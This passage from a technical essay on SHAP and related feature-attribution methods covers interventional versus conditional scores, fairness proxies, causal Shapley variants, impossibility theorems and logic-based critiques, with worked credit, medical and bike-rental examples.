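Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the user's purpose. Interventional SHAP suits someone who wants to understand a particular model, while conditional SHAP suits someone who mainly wants to learn about the data.

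Their example of the first case is a declined loan. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's features by interventional or conditional score. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen, because the model was linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its average subtracts exactly its interventional score from them. Still, the test shows that some applicants who followed the conditional ranking would change features that the model doesn't use.

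The second case used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the Lasso drops one of the 40 genes and keeps a correlated gene from outside the 40, interventional SHAP gives the dropped gene a score of zero. Conditional SHAP spreads the credit across the correlated group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

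Chen and colleagues got a similar result by replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Interventional SHAP then also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional SHAP values took six hours. A researcher who wants correlated features to share credit can therefore choose a model that spreads its coefficients across them.

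This settles most of the dispute about reliance. Which features a model relies on is a question about the model, so interventional SHAP is the version to use, although some of its evidence comes from inputs that never occur. Neither formula was built to identify what causes the real outcome.

### A model that never sees gender

The choice matters in practice when a lender leaves out a sensitive feature but keeps others that correlate with it. In the 2019 Apple Card case, women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input.

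Suppose a model adds 20 risk points for a career break and uses nothing else. Half the applicants are women, and 60% of the women and 20% of the men have had a break. Women therefore average 12 points and men 4. The model gives a woman with a career break 20 points, which is 12 above the overall average of 8. Interventional SHAP attributes all 12 to the break and none to gender. Conditional SHAP, with gender added to the list of features, attributes 10 to the break and 2 to gender. It gives every woman +2 for gender and every man −2, whether or not they have had a break.

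Both answers can mislead. The interventional score of zero is correct in that the program doesn't read gender, but a bank could present it as evidence that women and men get similar scores, when their averages differ by 8 points. The conditional score reflects this gap. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of death risk that used waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit, and Chen and colleagues suggest using this behavior to detect models that depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates.

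Sundararajan and Najmi see the same behaviour as a hazard. If a rule bars a model from using a feature, and the model doesn't use it, a regulator who sees a nonzero score could still conclude that the lender broke the rule. The 2 points also don't show whether the career break is fair to count. Comparing the average scores of women and men is a simpler way to detect the gap than either version of SHAP, and it needs the same information on gender. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also identify stand-in features.

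Interventional scores are more useful for the next step, finding where the gap comes from. They assign all 12 points to the career break, and someone who knows that women take more breaks can then ask whether the bank should count career breaks.

Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS doesn't use race explicitly, but critics feared that it relied on race indirectly through other variables, and outsiders couldn't run it. The researchers had COMPAS scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. From a broad class of models, they considered those that predicted the scores nearly as well as their reference model, and looked for the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among them. They concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors in the score. To reach this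 conclusion, they had to assume that at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company could check.

### What the Bank of England simulation measured

A June 2026 simulation seems to show that correlation between features makes all such scores untrustworthy. Cickovic and Serafino described it in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, which doesn't necessarily represent the Bank's views. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

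They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They compared each ranking with the weights that had generated the outcome, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

With independent features, the agreement for the top ten features was close to 1. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight moved up to replace it. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure "the true drivers of a model's behaviour".

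The design can't support that conclusion, because the weights describe how the outcome was generated and the scores describe a fitted model. When a ranking disagrees with the weights, either the scores are wrong about the model, or they are right and the model uses other features. In Janzing's two-input example, the outcome depends on x₁, and a model that outputs x₂ predicts it just as well. Interventional SHAP correctly gives x₂ all the credit for that model's output, but this would count as an error in the simulation.

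Correlated features make such substitutions easy, since a model can predict well using either one of a pair. If the model is inaccurate, the importance calculated from it also need not match importance in the process that generated the data, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) warns.

Linear regression allows a partial check because its interventional scores follow directly from the fitted coefficients, however strongly the features correlate. Averaging the absolute scores therefore ranks features by the size of the coefficient times the feature's typical spread. That ranking can't be wrong about the fitted model. If it differs from the ranking by true weights, either the regression estimated the weights badly or the features have unequal spreads, which affect the scores but not the weights. Comparing the scores with the fitted coefficients would show which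 explanation is right. With 50,000 rows and mild correlations, regression usually estimates weights precisely, so low agreement between the two rankings would need explaining. Forests and neural networks have no such coefficients, so checking their scores requires direct tests on the models.

The simulation does give good evidence for the narrower warning that an analyst who fits one model to correlated data and reads its SHAP ranking as a list of what drives the outcome will often be wrong. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated features and reporting one score per group. This helps under either reading, because it no longer matters which feature in the group the model used.

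### When is it safe to drop a feature?

Analysts often discard the features with the smallest average absolute SHAP scores, assuming they have little effect on the model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this assumption can fail even when the average is exactly zero. They count a feature as safe to discard if the model gives the same output for every two inputs that differ only in that feature. In their counterexample, the values of two features lie on a ring and the model depends on the first feature. Interventional SHAP gives that feature a score of zero at every point on the ring.

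A version with four records fits on paper. Let the only possible records (x₁, x₂) be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1\,(1 - 4x_2^2)$$

On all four records the output equals x₁. We can compute the Shapley value of x₁ for the record (1, 0), using the four records as background data. With nothing revealed, the average output is 0. Revealing x₁ alone gives outputs of 1, 1, −3 and −3, an average of −1. Revealing x₂ alone gives an average of 0, and revealing both gives 1. So x₁ contributes −1 when it comes first and +1 when it comes second, and its Shapley value is zero, as it is for the other three records. An analyst going by these scores would drop x₁, the only feature that reproduces the output on every record, and keep x₂.

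The −3s come from inputs like (1, 1), which never occur, and the model's behaviour on them cancels its behaviour on real records. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose scoring those inputs too. The analyst first shuffles each column of the data separately, which breaks the correlations and produces every combination of values. In the four-record example, the shuffled data include (1, 1), where x₁ scores −2, and the average absolute score for x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5.

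They prove that a feature scores zero on all such combinations if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on it for any of them. They also prove a bound for scores that are small but not zero. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's average absolute score on shuffled data is at most ε, then the mean squared difference between the model and some function that doesn't use the feature is less than d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for Kernel SHAP even if it approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

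The bound is loose. A function that always returns 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, so its mean squared difference from the model is at most 0.25. The bound is below 0.25 only when ε is below 0.0025 for 10 features, or below 0.0001 for 50. The bound also applies to an average over the shuffled records, so the match could be worse on real records if they make up a small part of the combinations.

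Shuffling can also lead an analyst to keep more features than necessary. If a model outputs the average of two features that are always equal, each gets a substantial score on shuffled data, even though a model using only one of them would give the same output for every real record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for selecting features, since better methods exist. Their advice is for the many analysts who already use it this way, and it adds only the shuffling step to their work.

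## Do the scores show what causes the outcome in the world?

A model may need a feature to predict well even when that feature has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a credit-repair firm gets the declined applicant's late payments deleted from the record. The bank's formula now returns 20 instead of 80, but the applicant's income, debts and habits are what they were, and so is the chance of default. The word "effect" could mean either of these:

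$$\underbrace{f(L{=}1,\,D{=}1) - f(L{=}0,\,D{=}1)}_{\text{effect on the prediction}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(L{=}1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(L{=}0)]}_{\text{effect on the real outcome}}$$

Here f is the bank's formula, Y is whether the borrower defaults, and do(·) now means changing whether the borrower really pays late. We can calculate from the formula that the effect on the prediction is 60 points, but we can't calculate the effect on default that way. The effect on default could be zero if a lost job causes both late payments and defaults.

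Interventional SHAP measures only how features affect the model's output, as Janzing and colleagues intended. Models are trained to use any input that improves predictions, including consequences of the outcome and features that only help to interpret other features. A score can therefore correctly describe a feature's effect on the model's output but have the wrong sign for its effect on the outcome in the world.

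### A large breakfast before a blood test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example of this that is simple enough to compute. A patient takes a blood test for diabetes but ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast first. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population 15% have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and is unrelated to who has diabetes. The best possible prediction from the two features is

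$$P(Y{=}1 \mid G, C) \approx \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The formula subtracts the part of the reading that breakfast accounts for and judges what is left, so carbohydrates enter with a minus sign.

Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 143 after a large breakfast with a carbohydrate value of 85. Knowing only the carbohydrate value leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. Knowing only the glucose reading raises it to 74%, and knowing both gives 47%. Under conditional SHAP, carbohydrates contribute 0 points if the analyst reveals them first and −27 if they come second, so their average score is about −14. Glucose scores about +46.

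In the equation, eating has no effect on Y, but someone who read the −14 causally would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. The score does describe the model correctly, because the model lowers its output as carbohydrates increase. This adjustment makes sense because a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large meal. Interventional SHAP has the same problem, since raising C always lowers the formula's output.

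Glucose is a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are unrelated in the population, but they become related once we know the glucose reading. Among patients with a reading of 143, those who ate little are more likely to be diabetic, because something other than food must have raised their glucose. Carbohydrate intake is a *suppressor*, a feature linked to the outcome through a collider. It carries no information about diabetes by itself and is useful only for removing noise from the glucose reading. Statisticians have defined suppressors in several conflicting ways, and this is the definition Martin and Haufe adopt.

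### Confounders and mediators

A *confounder* is a factor that affects both a feature and the outcome. The SHAP software's documentation includes a warning about confounders, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, in which Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict who would renew. The three features with the highest average SHAP scores were the discount offered, advertising spend and the number of bugs the customer reported, and none of them had the effect that its scores suggested.

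Sales staff in the simulation gave larger discounts to customers who needed the product less, and those customers were less likely to renew. The model had no data on need, so it predicted a lower chance of renewal for customers with large discounts, although a discount actually made renewal slightly more likely. Bug reports raised the predicted chance of renewal because keen customers file more of them. But in the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely.

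Advertising also had no effect on renewals, but spending was higher for frequent users and after recent upgrades, and both frequent use and recent upgrades increased renewals. The model used advertising as a proxy for both. These confounders were in the data, so Dillon and colleagues could adjust for them. They predicted advertising spend and renewal separately from the confounders, then tested whether the leftover variation in spend was related to the leftover variation in renewal. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same adjustment would not work for the discount, because nobody had recorded need.

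A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts. In the same simulation, sales calls led to more interactions with the customer, which increased renewals. In the units of the simulation's renewal formula, each call added 0.005 directly, 0.015 through the extra interaction and 0.018 by making the customer feel more need for the product. If a model had learned that formula perfectly, interventional SHAP would credit calls with only the 0.005, because revealing the value for calls does not change the values the method draws for the other features. A manager deciding whether to make another call needs the total effect of 0.038, which is over seven times as large.

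### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a value function that includes such indirect effects:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues wrote the same expression but applied do(·) to the model's input fields. Here do(·) applies to the factors in the world, so masked features change if the revealed ones affect them. For example, the method draws colder temperatures when the analyst reveals that it is winter, but revealing a cold temperature does not change how it draws the season.

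Each marginal contribution is then the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. The *direct effect* is the change in output from inserting the feature's value while the masked features keep their previous distribution. The *indirect effect* is the further change in output when the inserted value changes that distribution.

Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone and ignores the season, subtracting 100 rentals for each degree below the yearly average. December days are normally 10 degrees below average, but one December day is only 4 below, so the model predicts 400 fewer rentals than average. If the analyst reveals the season first, the expected temperature drops by 10 degrees and the prediction falls by 1,000, an entirely indirect effect. Revealing the temperature then adds 600 back. If the analyst reveals the temperature first, temperature gets −400 and season gets 0.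 Averaging the two orders gives −500 for season and +100 for temperature, which makes sense for a mild day in a cold month. Interventional SHAP would give temperature the full −400.

To use the method, an analyst must supply a rough causal order of the features. Where several features share a place in that order, the analyst must also decide whether they influence one another or have a hidden common cause. The scores depend on these decisions, even with the model and the data unchanged:

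| Assumed relation | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Season affects temperature | −500 | +100 |
| Temperature affects season | 0 | −400 |
| A hidden factor affects both | 0 | −400 |
| Each affects the other | −500 | +100 |

In this example, common sense rules out three of the rows. For obesity and sleep apnoea, another pair that Heskes and colleagues discuss, a common cause and mutual influence are both plausible. The correlation between the two features is consistent with either, so it can't be used to determine which is correct.

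Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on bike rental data from Washington, D.C. They compared two days with temperatures of about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December, for which the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Interventional SHAP gave almost the same explanation for both days. Causal Shapley values gave credit to season as well as temperature, so their explanations for the two days differed. That is closer to how people would explain the numbers, but there was no correct answer to check against, and Heskes and colleagues wanted user studies to confirm the benefit.

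Causal Shapley values aren't affected by one kind of mistake in the causal graph, which is adding an arrow of zero strength between two inputs. An earlier method, asymmetric Shapley values, can be affected because it averages only over orders in which causes come before effects. In an example with two inputs that each score 1/4, adding such an arrow changes the asymmetric scores to 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

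A later benchmark was less favourable to causal Shapley values. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) reports a mean error of 58.75 for them and 6.84 for its own method. However, the target scores come from the paper's own definition of a desirable attribution, so the gap mostly reflects a difference in what the methods are meant to measure.

A more basic limit is that these scores still divide the model's output. For the patient with the large breakfast, the causal Shapley value of carbohydrates is about −17, further from zero than before. Martin and Haufe simulated this case and also found that heavy breakfasts still had negative scores.

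### Intervening on the other features

Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley), scores features against the real outcome Y instead of the model's output. It also treats the feature under study differently from the features already revealed. The analyst observes feature j but sets the others, S, by hand:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

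Each score is then the average of these differences over every group S, using the usual Shapley weights. If a doctor forces the patient's glucose to 143 with an infusion, the reading is no longer evidence about diabetes, and the breakfast no longer helps explain it. Learning about the breakfast therefore leaves the probability at 15%, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. Glucose keeps its score because controlling what patients eat doesn't make their glucose readings any less informative.

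The table compares the methods for this patient, whose predicted probability rose by 32 points, from 15% to 47%. It includes do-Shapley values, which also use the real outcome but set every revealed feature by hand, including the one under study.

| Method | Glucose | Carbohydrates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | +46 | −14 | 32 |
| Causal Shapley values | +49 | −17 | 32 |
| cc-Shapley | +46 | 0 | 46 |
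| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cc-Shapley scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction, which Martin and Haufe accept as a consequence of treating the features unequally. The +46 for glucose is a more serious problem for anyone looking for causes, because diabetes raises glucose in this example and lowering the reading would not cure the disease. The method removes associations that come from colliders and keeps the rest, so a nonzero score still doesn't identify a cause. The zeros from do-Shapley are the correct answer to the causal question, but Martin and Haufe see them as a drawback because they want to know which features, like glucose, are informative about diabetes.

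The method assumes a known causal graph and no hidden confounders. It also needs two fitted models for every feature and every group of other features, which limits it to small problems.

In 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features, Martin and Haufe compared the weight of one feature with and without a second feature as context. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the weight a lot, but setting its value by intervention did not change the weight. An algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the data, but the data had the linear effects and non-Gaussian noise that the algorithm requires.

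Colliders can also reverse the sign of a real cause's score. Another simulation was designed so that a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values counted it as evidence against diabetes. The cc-Shapley scores had the right sign.

On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley scores were closer than ordinary Shapley scores to each protein's relation with the target when considered alone. This is weak evidence, since Martin and Haufe themselves argue that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

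They did not test the method with a wrong graph, but one of their lemmas shows what could happen. If an analyst draws glucose and carbohydrates as two separate causes of diabetes, with no arrows leading out of diabetes and no confounders, the lemma implies that setting a feature is equivalent to observing it. The large breakfast's score is then negative again.

### Estimating the graph from data

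In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to infer the causal graph from data so that the analyst doesn't have to draw it. Their method starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link when the two variables are statistically independent, given some of the others. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. Several graphs often fit equally well, so it estimates the strength of each link in the candidate graphs and averages the estimates. Finally, it multiplies each feature's Shapley terms by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome and rescales the results to add up to the prediction.

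In one simulated test, smoking and stress caused lung cancer and also led people to drink coffee, which had no effect on cancer. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95 and smoking 3.24. Causal SHAP gave coffee 0 and smoking 5.35, close to the target of 5.22, which was a SHAP score from an analysis that left coffee out.

In a second, harder simulation, sleep affected heart risk only through body mass index. Sleep's target score was 3.64, but Causal SHAP gave it 2.24 and Kernel SHAP gave it 0.32.

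The results on real medical data provide little evidence about causes. Ng and colleagues added features in order from highest to lowest score and measured how well the model predicted at each step. On colorectal cancer records, Causal SHAP reached 0.627 and Kernel SHAP 0.626, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.02 between runs. Features also do well on this test if they help prediction, whether or not they cause anything.

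Causal SHAP gives a score of zero to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model uses that feature. When a model uses coffee, the rescaling passes coffee's share to smoking and stress. This would mislead an auditor checking what the model relies on, so Causal SHAP is a poor substitute for interventional SHAP. In the breakfast example, the scores are undefined because no feature has a causal path to diabetes in the correct graph, which makes every feature's share zero divided by zero.

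Causal SHAP assumes that the data include every relevant variable. If smoking were missing from the data, coffee and cancer would still be correlated, and the algorithm would keep a link between them. If it directed that link from coffee to cancer, Causal SHAP would credit coffee as a cause. Ng and colleagues leave hidden variables and uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

The harm from a wrong graph depends on where its errors are. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests a related method on graphs with up to 75% of the arrows removed, added or reversed. In a gene simulation, the method did about as well as with a perfect graph when the errors were extra arrows or involved only genes with no causal role. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) found that scores for census income data changed when a detailed graph replaced a coarse ordering of the features. It adds that a method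 should be somewhat sensitive to the graph, since a real change in the causal assumptions should change the scores.

An analyst who isn't sure which causal graph is right can compute the scores under several. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* (Bucur, 2025) mentions a study of COVID-19 in the United States that considered three plausible partial graphs. Conclusions that hold under every plausible graph are safer to report, though all of the graphs could be missing the same confounder.

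### How to word a SHAP finding

Most applied studies have no causal graph, but some still describe their scores causally. Sarpong and Commey say that three kinds of claim have appeared in published papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

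They reject all three unless the study adds strong assumptions about how the data arose. That seems too strict for the first, which can fairly summarize an interventional score if the study states its baseline. The second is wrong even for the bank's formula, where late payments have a score of 40 but removing them lowers the prediction by 60. The third is a claim about the world, which none of the standard scores can support.

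Attieh, Al Hazzouri and colleagues (2026) use more careful wording in *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of models that predict heart damage from cancer treatment. One model, built on 4,960 patients, used as a predictor the absence of ACE inhibitors or diuretics, which are common heart and blood pressure drugs. Attieh and colleagues write that such features are more plausibly markers of a patient's heart condition, or of the reasons for prescribing the drugs, than causes of the damage. A reader would therefore not take the model as advice on whom to treat.

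For the subscription service, the causal claim would be "Larger discounts make customers less likely to renew." The scores support only a claim about predictions, which a report could word as "The model predicted that customers offered larger discounts were less likely to renew than the average customer. Sales staff gave these discounts to customers who seemed less interested, so the scores do not show how a discount affects renewal." This wording includes the comparison and the likely confounder.

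A causal claim is sometimes justified. In the same simulation, the model accurately estimated the effect of the regional economy on renewals, because the economy was unrelated to the other features and to anything unrecorded. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is rare in ordinary data and more common where a company has run experiments. If the service had assigned its discounts at random, customers with large and small discounts would have needed the product equally on average, and a difference in their renewals would have been evidence of the discounts' effect.

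## Do the scores say which changes would alter a prediction?

A declined applicant may not care what causes default, only what would have to be different on the application for the bank's model to approve it. The answer depends only on the model, so hidden confounders don't matter. Interventional SHAP also describes the model, but its scores don't answer the question, even for a formula with two yes-or-no features.

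### Different models, same scores

Suppose the bank now approves any risk score below 30. As shown earlier, the additive model 10 + 40L + 30D gives the declined applicant the same prediction (80) and the same scores (40 and 30) as the bank's own formula. Clearing the late payments would lower the prediction to 20 under the bank's formula, which is low enough for approval, but only to 40 under the additive model. Someone who has only the prediction and the two scores therefore can't tell whether clearing the late payments would get the applicant the loan.

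Many other models share these scores. Let a be the output for someone with only late payments and b the output for someone with only high debt. If the clean record gives 10 and both problems together give 80, the Shapley value of late payments is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a - 10) + (80 - b)\bigr] = 35 + \tfrac{a-b}{2}$$

This equals 40 whenever a is 10 more than b, whatever the two outputs are.

| Model | Both problems | After clearing late payments | After clearing debt |
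|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 20L + 10D + 40LD | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 + 40L + 30D | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 + 80L + 70D − 80LD | 80 | 80 | 90 |

In the last row, clearing the late payments doesn't change the score, and clearing the debt makes it worse. A flexible model could learn something like this formula from a few unusual records, although no bank would write it by hand.

In all three models, clearing late payments lowers the score by 10 points more than clearing debt does, so the two features are ranked correctly. With three features, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the model is 10 + 30L + 50DJ, where J is 1 if the applicant recently changed jobs. An applicant with all three problems scores 90. Late payments get 30 of those points, and debt and the job change get 25 each. Clearing the late payments lowers the prediction by 30, but clearing either of the others lowers it by 50, so the top-ranked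 feature is the least effective one to change.

The analyst had the answer before computing the scores, because the loan's value function includes an entry for an applicant with high debt only. That entry is 20, which is the number the applicant wants to know. Averaging over orders combines it with the other entries. Interaction values would distinguish the three models in the table, but running the model once on the changed application is a simpler way to test a single proposed change.

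### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline, which is the efficiency property again. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a *linear* method, in their sense, gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated.

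A model with one feature is enough to see why the scores fail. Completeness then leaves no freedom, because the score has to be the prediction minus the baseline average. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 a year and the background data are two people who earn 30,000 and 90,000. Measure income in thousands and compare two models:

- The first gives a risk of 90 − income. The applicant gets 40, and the two others get 60 and 0, an average of 30. Income scores +10.
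- The second gives a risk of income − 10 up to an income of 60, after which the risk falls by one point for every 3,000 earned. The applicant again gets 40, and the others get 20 and 40, also an average of 30. Income again scores +10.

A raise of 5,000 lowers the applicant's risk to 35 in the first model and increases it to 45 in the second. The same method can pair any behaviour near the applicant with any score. We choose how the model responds to small changes, then adjust its predictions further away until the background average produces the score we want. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since in a model that ignores every feature except income, income keeps the same score and the other features score zero.

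The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around the applicant's value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the range of changes being considered. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous features, although they note that the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem doesn't cover late payments and high debt, which have two values each, so the table above needed a separate calculation. Second, the class of possible models must include any function that behaves in the specified way near the applicant and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this condition.

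Now suppose a user wants to decide from the scores whether the output falls or rises with income. Call the rate of correct answers for falling models *specificity* and the rate for rising models *sensitivity*, each taken for the model on which the user's rule does worst. Under the two conditions, every rule based on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 0 and 1, so both already reach this limit. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Without more knowledge of the model, that inference is not guaranteed to be better than a guess.

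The two rates refer to the worst model in the class, so they limit what the scores can guarantee but don't imply that the scores mislead half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline that averages zero, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. Other baselines can lower this rate. It is about 15% if n = 2 and the baseline equals 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

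### Tests on trained networks

The theorem allows for models that nobody would train, so experiments matter here. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tables (one of credit approvals) and three image collections. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher average output. They then tried to predict that direction from whether the feature's score exceeded a threshold. SHAP came close to random guessing on almost every dataset, and it did no better at finding the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. The model's slope at the example did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images.

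The direction test uses the scores in a way that can understate what they reveal. In a linear model, a SHAP score is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, so the score's sign depends on whether the applicant is above or below average. In the earlier example of the additive credit model, 10 of the 100 applicants have high debt. An applicant without high debt gets a score of −3 for debt, yet taking on high debt would raise that applicant's risk by 30. A threshold on the score can therefore do badly even for a linear model, where dividing the score by the feature's difference from its average would recover the coefficient exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the threshold rule because other published work uses it. Their experiment is good evidence against that practice, but it doesn't measure the most a careful analyst could infer from the scores.

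The theorem does not apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear, because the scores then determine its response to any change. If the proposed change is tiny, the slope at the applicant's record is enough to predict the response. SHAP can still fail in this case because its scores depend on the model's behaviour at distant baseline values. Knowing a limit on how steeply the output can change does not make the scores sufficient, since the counterexamples can have gentle slopes.

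Such a limit does make direct testing reliable. An analyst can run the model on many inputs sampled near the applicant's, and each extra run lowers the chance of missing a change. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially as features are added, although checking one specific change still takes only one run.

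### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Another line of criticism comes from researchers who explain models with formal logic. Their complaint is that SHAP can give no credit to a feature that settles the output and positive credit to a feature that makes no difference to it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a small regression tree, a decision tree that returns a number. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, list its outputs:

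| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. As long as feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1, and feature 2 has no influence. The critics treat all four inputs as equally likely, which makes the features independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree. With nothing revealed, the average output is 0.75. Revealing feature 1 gives 1, revealing feature 2 gives (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25, and revealing both gives 1. The scores are

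$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0 \qquad\quad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The arithmetic in the criticism is therefore correct, and the gap between the two scores can be as large as we like. If we replace −0.5 and 1.5 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, feature 1 still scores 0 and feature 2 scores α. With α = 100, feature 2 scores 100 even though the output stays at 1 whether feature 2 is 0 or 1.

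The critics' standard for what should get credit is the *abductive explanation*. This is a set of features S that guarantees the output when they keep their values, whatever the other features do:

$$\text{for every input } x' : \quad x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

The set must also be minimal, so that dropping any feature from it loses the guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. In the tree, the only abductive explanation is feature 1 alone, so feature 2 is irrelevant. An irrelevant feature is also never needed to change the output, because if changing a group of features that includes it can alter the output, changing only others in that group can too.

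*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that misleading cases of several kinds exist for any number of features above two or three. Marques-Silva and colleagues also give a classifier with four features in which the first two guarantee the output but score zero, while the other two are irrelevant but score −0.042 and −0.208. Létoffé and colleagues add an example with a continuous output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the examples are too artificial by saying that there are a great many of them. Neither this response nor the earlier results show how often misleading cases occur in models that people use.

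The problem also arises in the loan example, without a contrived tree. If the bank approves risk scores below 30, it declines everyone with late payments (scores of 30 or 80) and approves everyone without them (10 or 20). Debt doesn't affect the decision, yet it gets 30 of the 70 points. Those points reflect how debt raises the risk score, but an applicant with both debt and late payments who pays off only the debt will still be declined.

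### Changing the value function

The critics don't blame Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the fault to the value function, and they propose to replace the average output with a test of whether the revealed features guarantee the output:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the regression tree, this function is 1 when feature 1 is in the set and 0 when it isn't, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In general, a feature scores zero under this rule if and only if it is irrelevant. The rule also works for outputs that aren't numbers, such as types of disease, because it depends only on whether the output stays the same.

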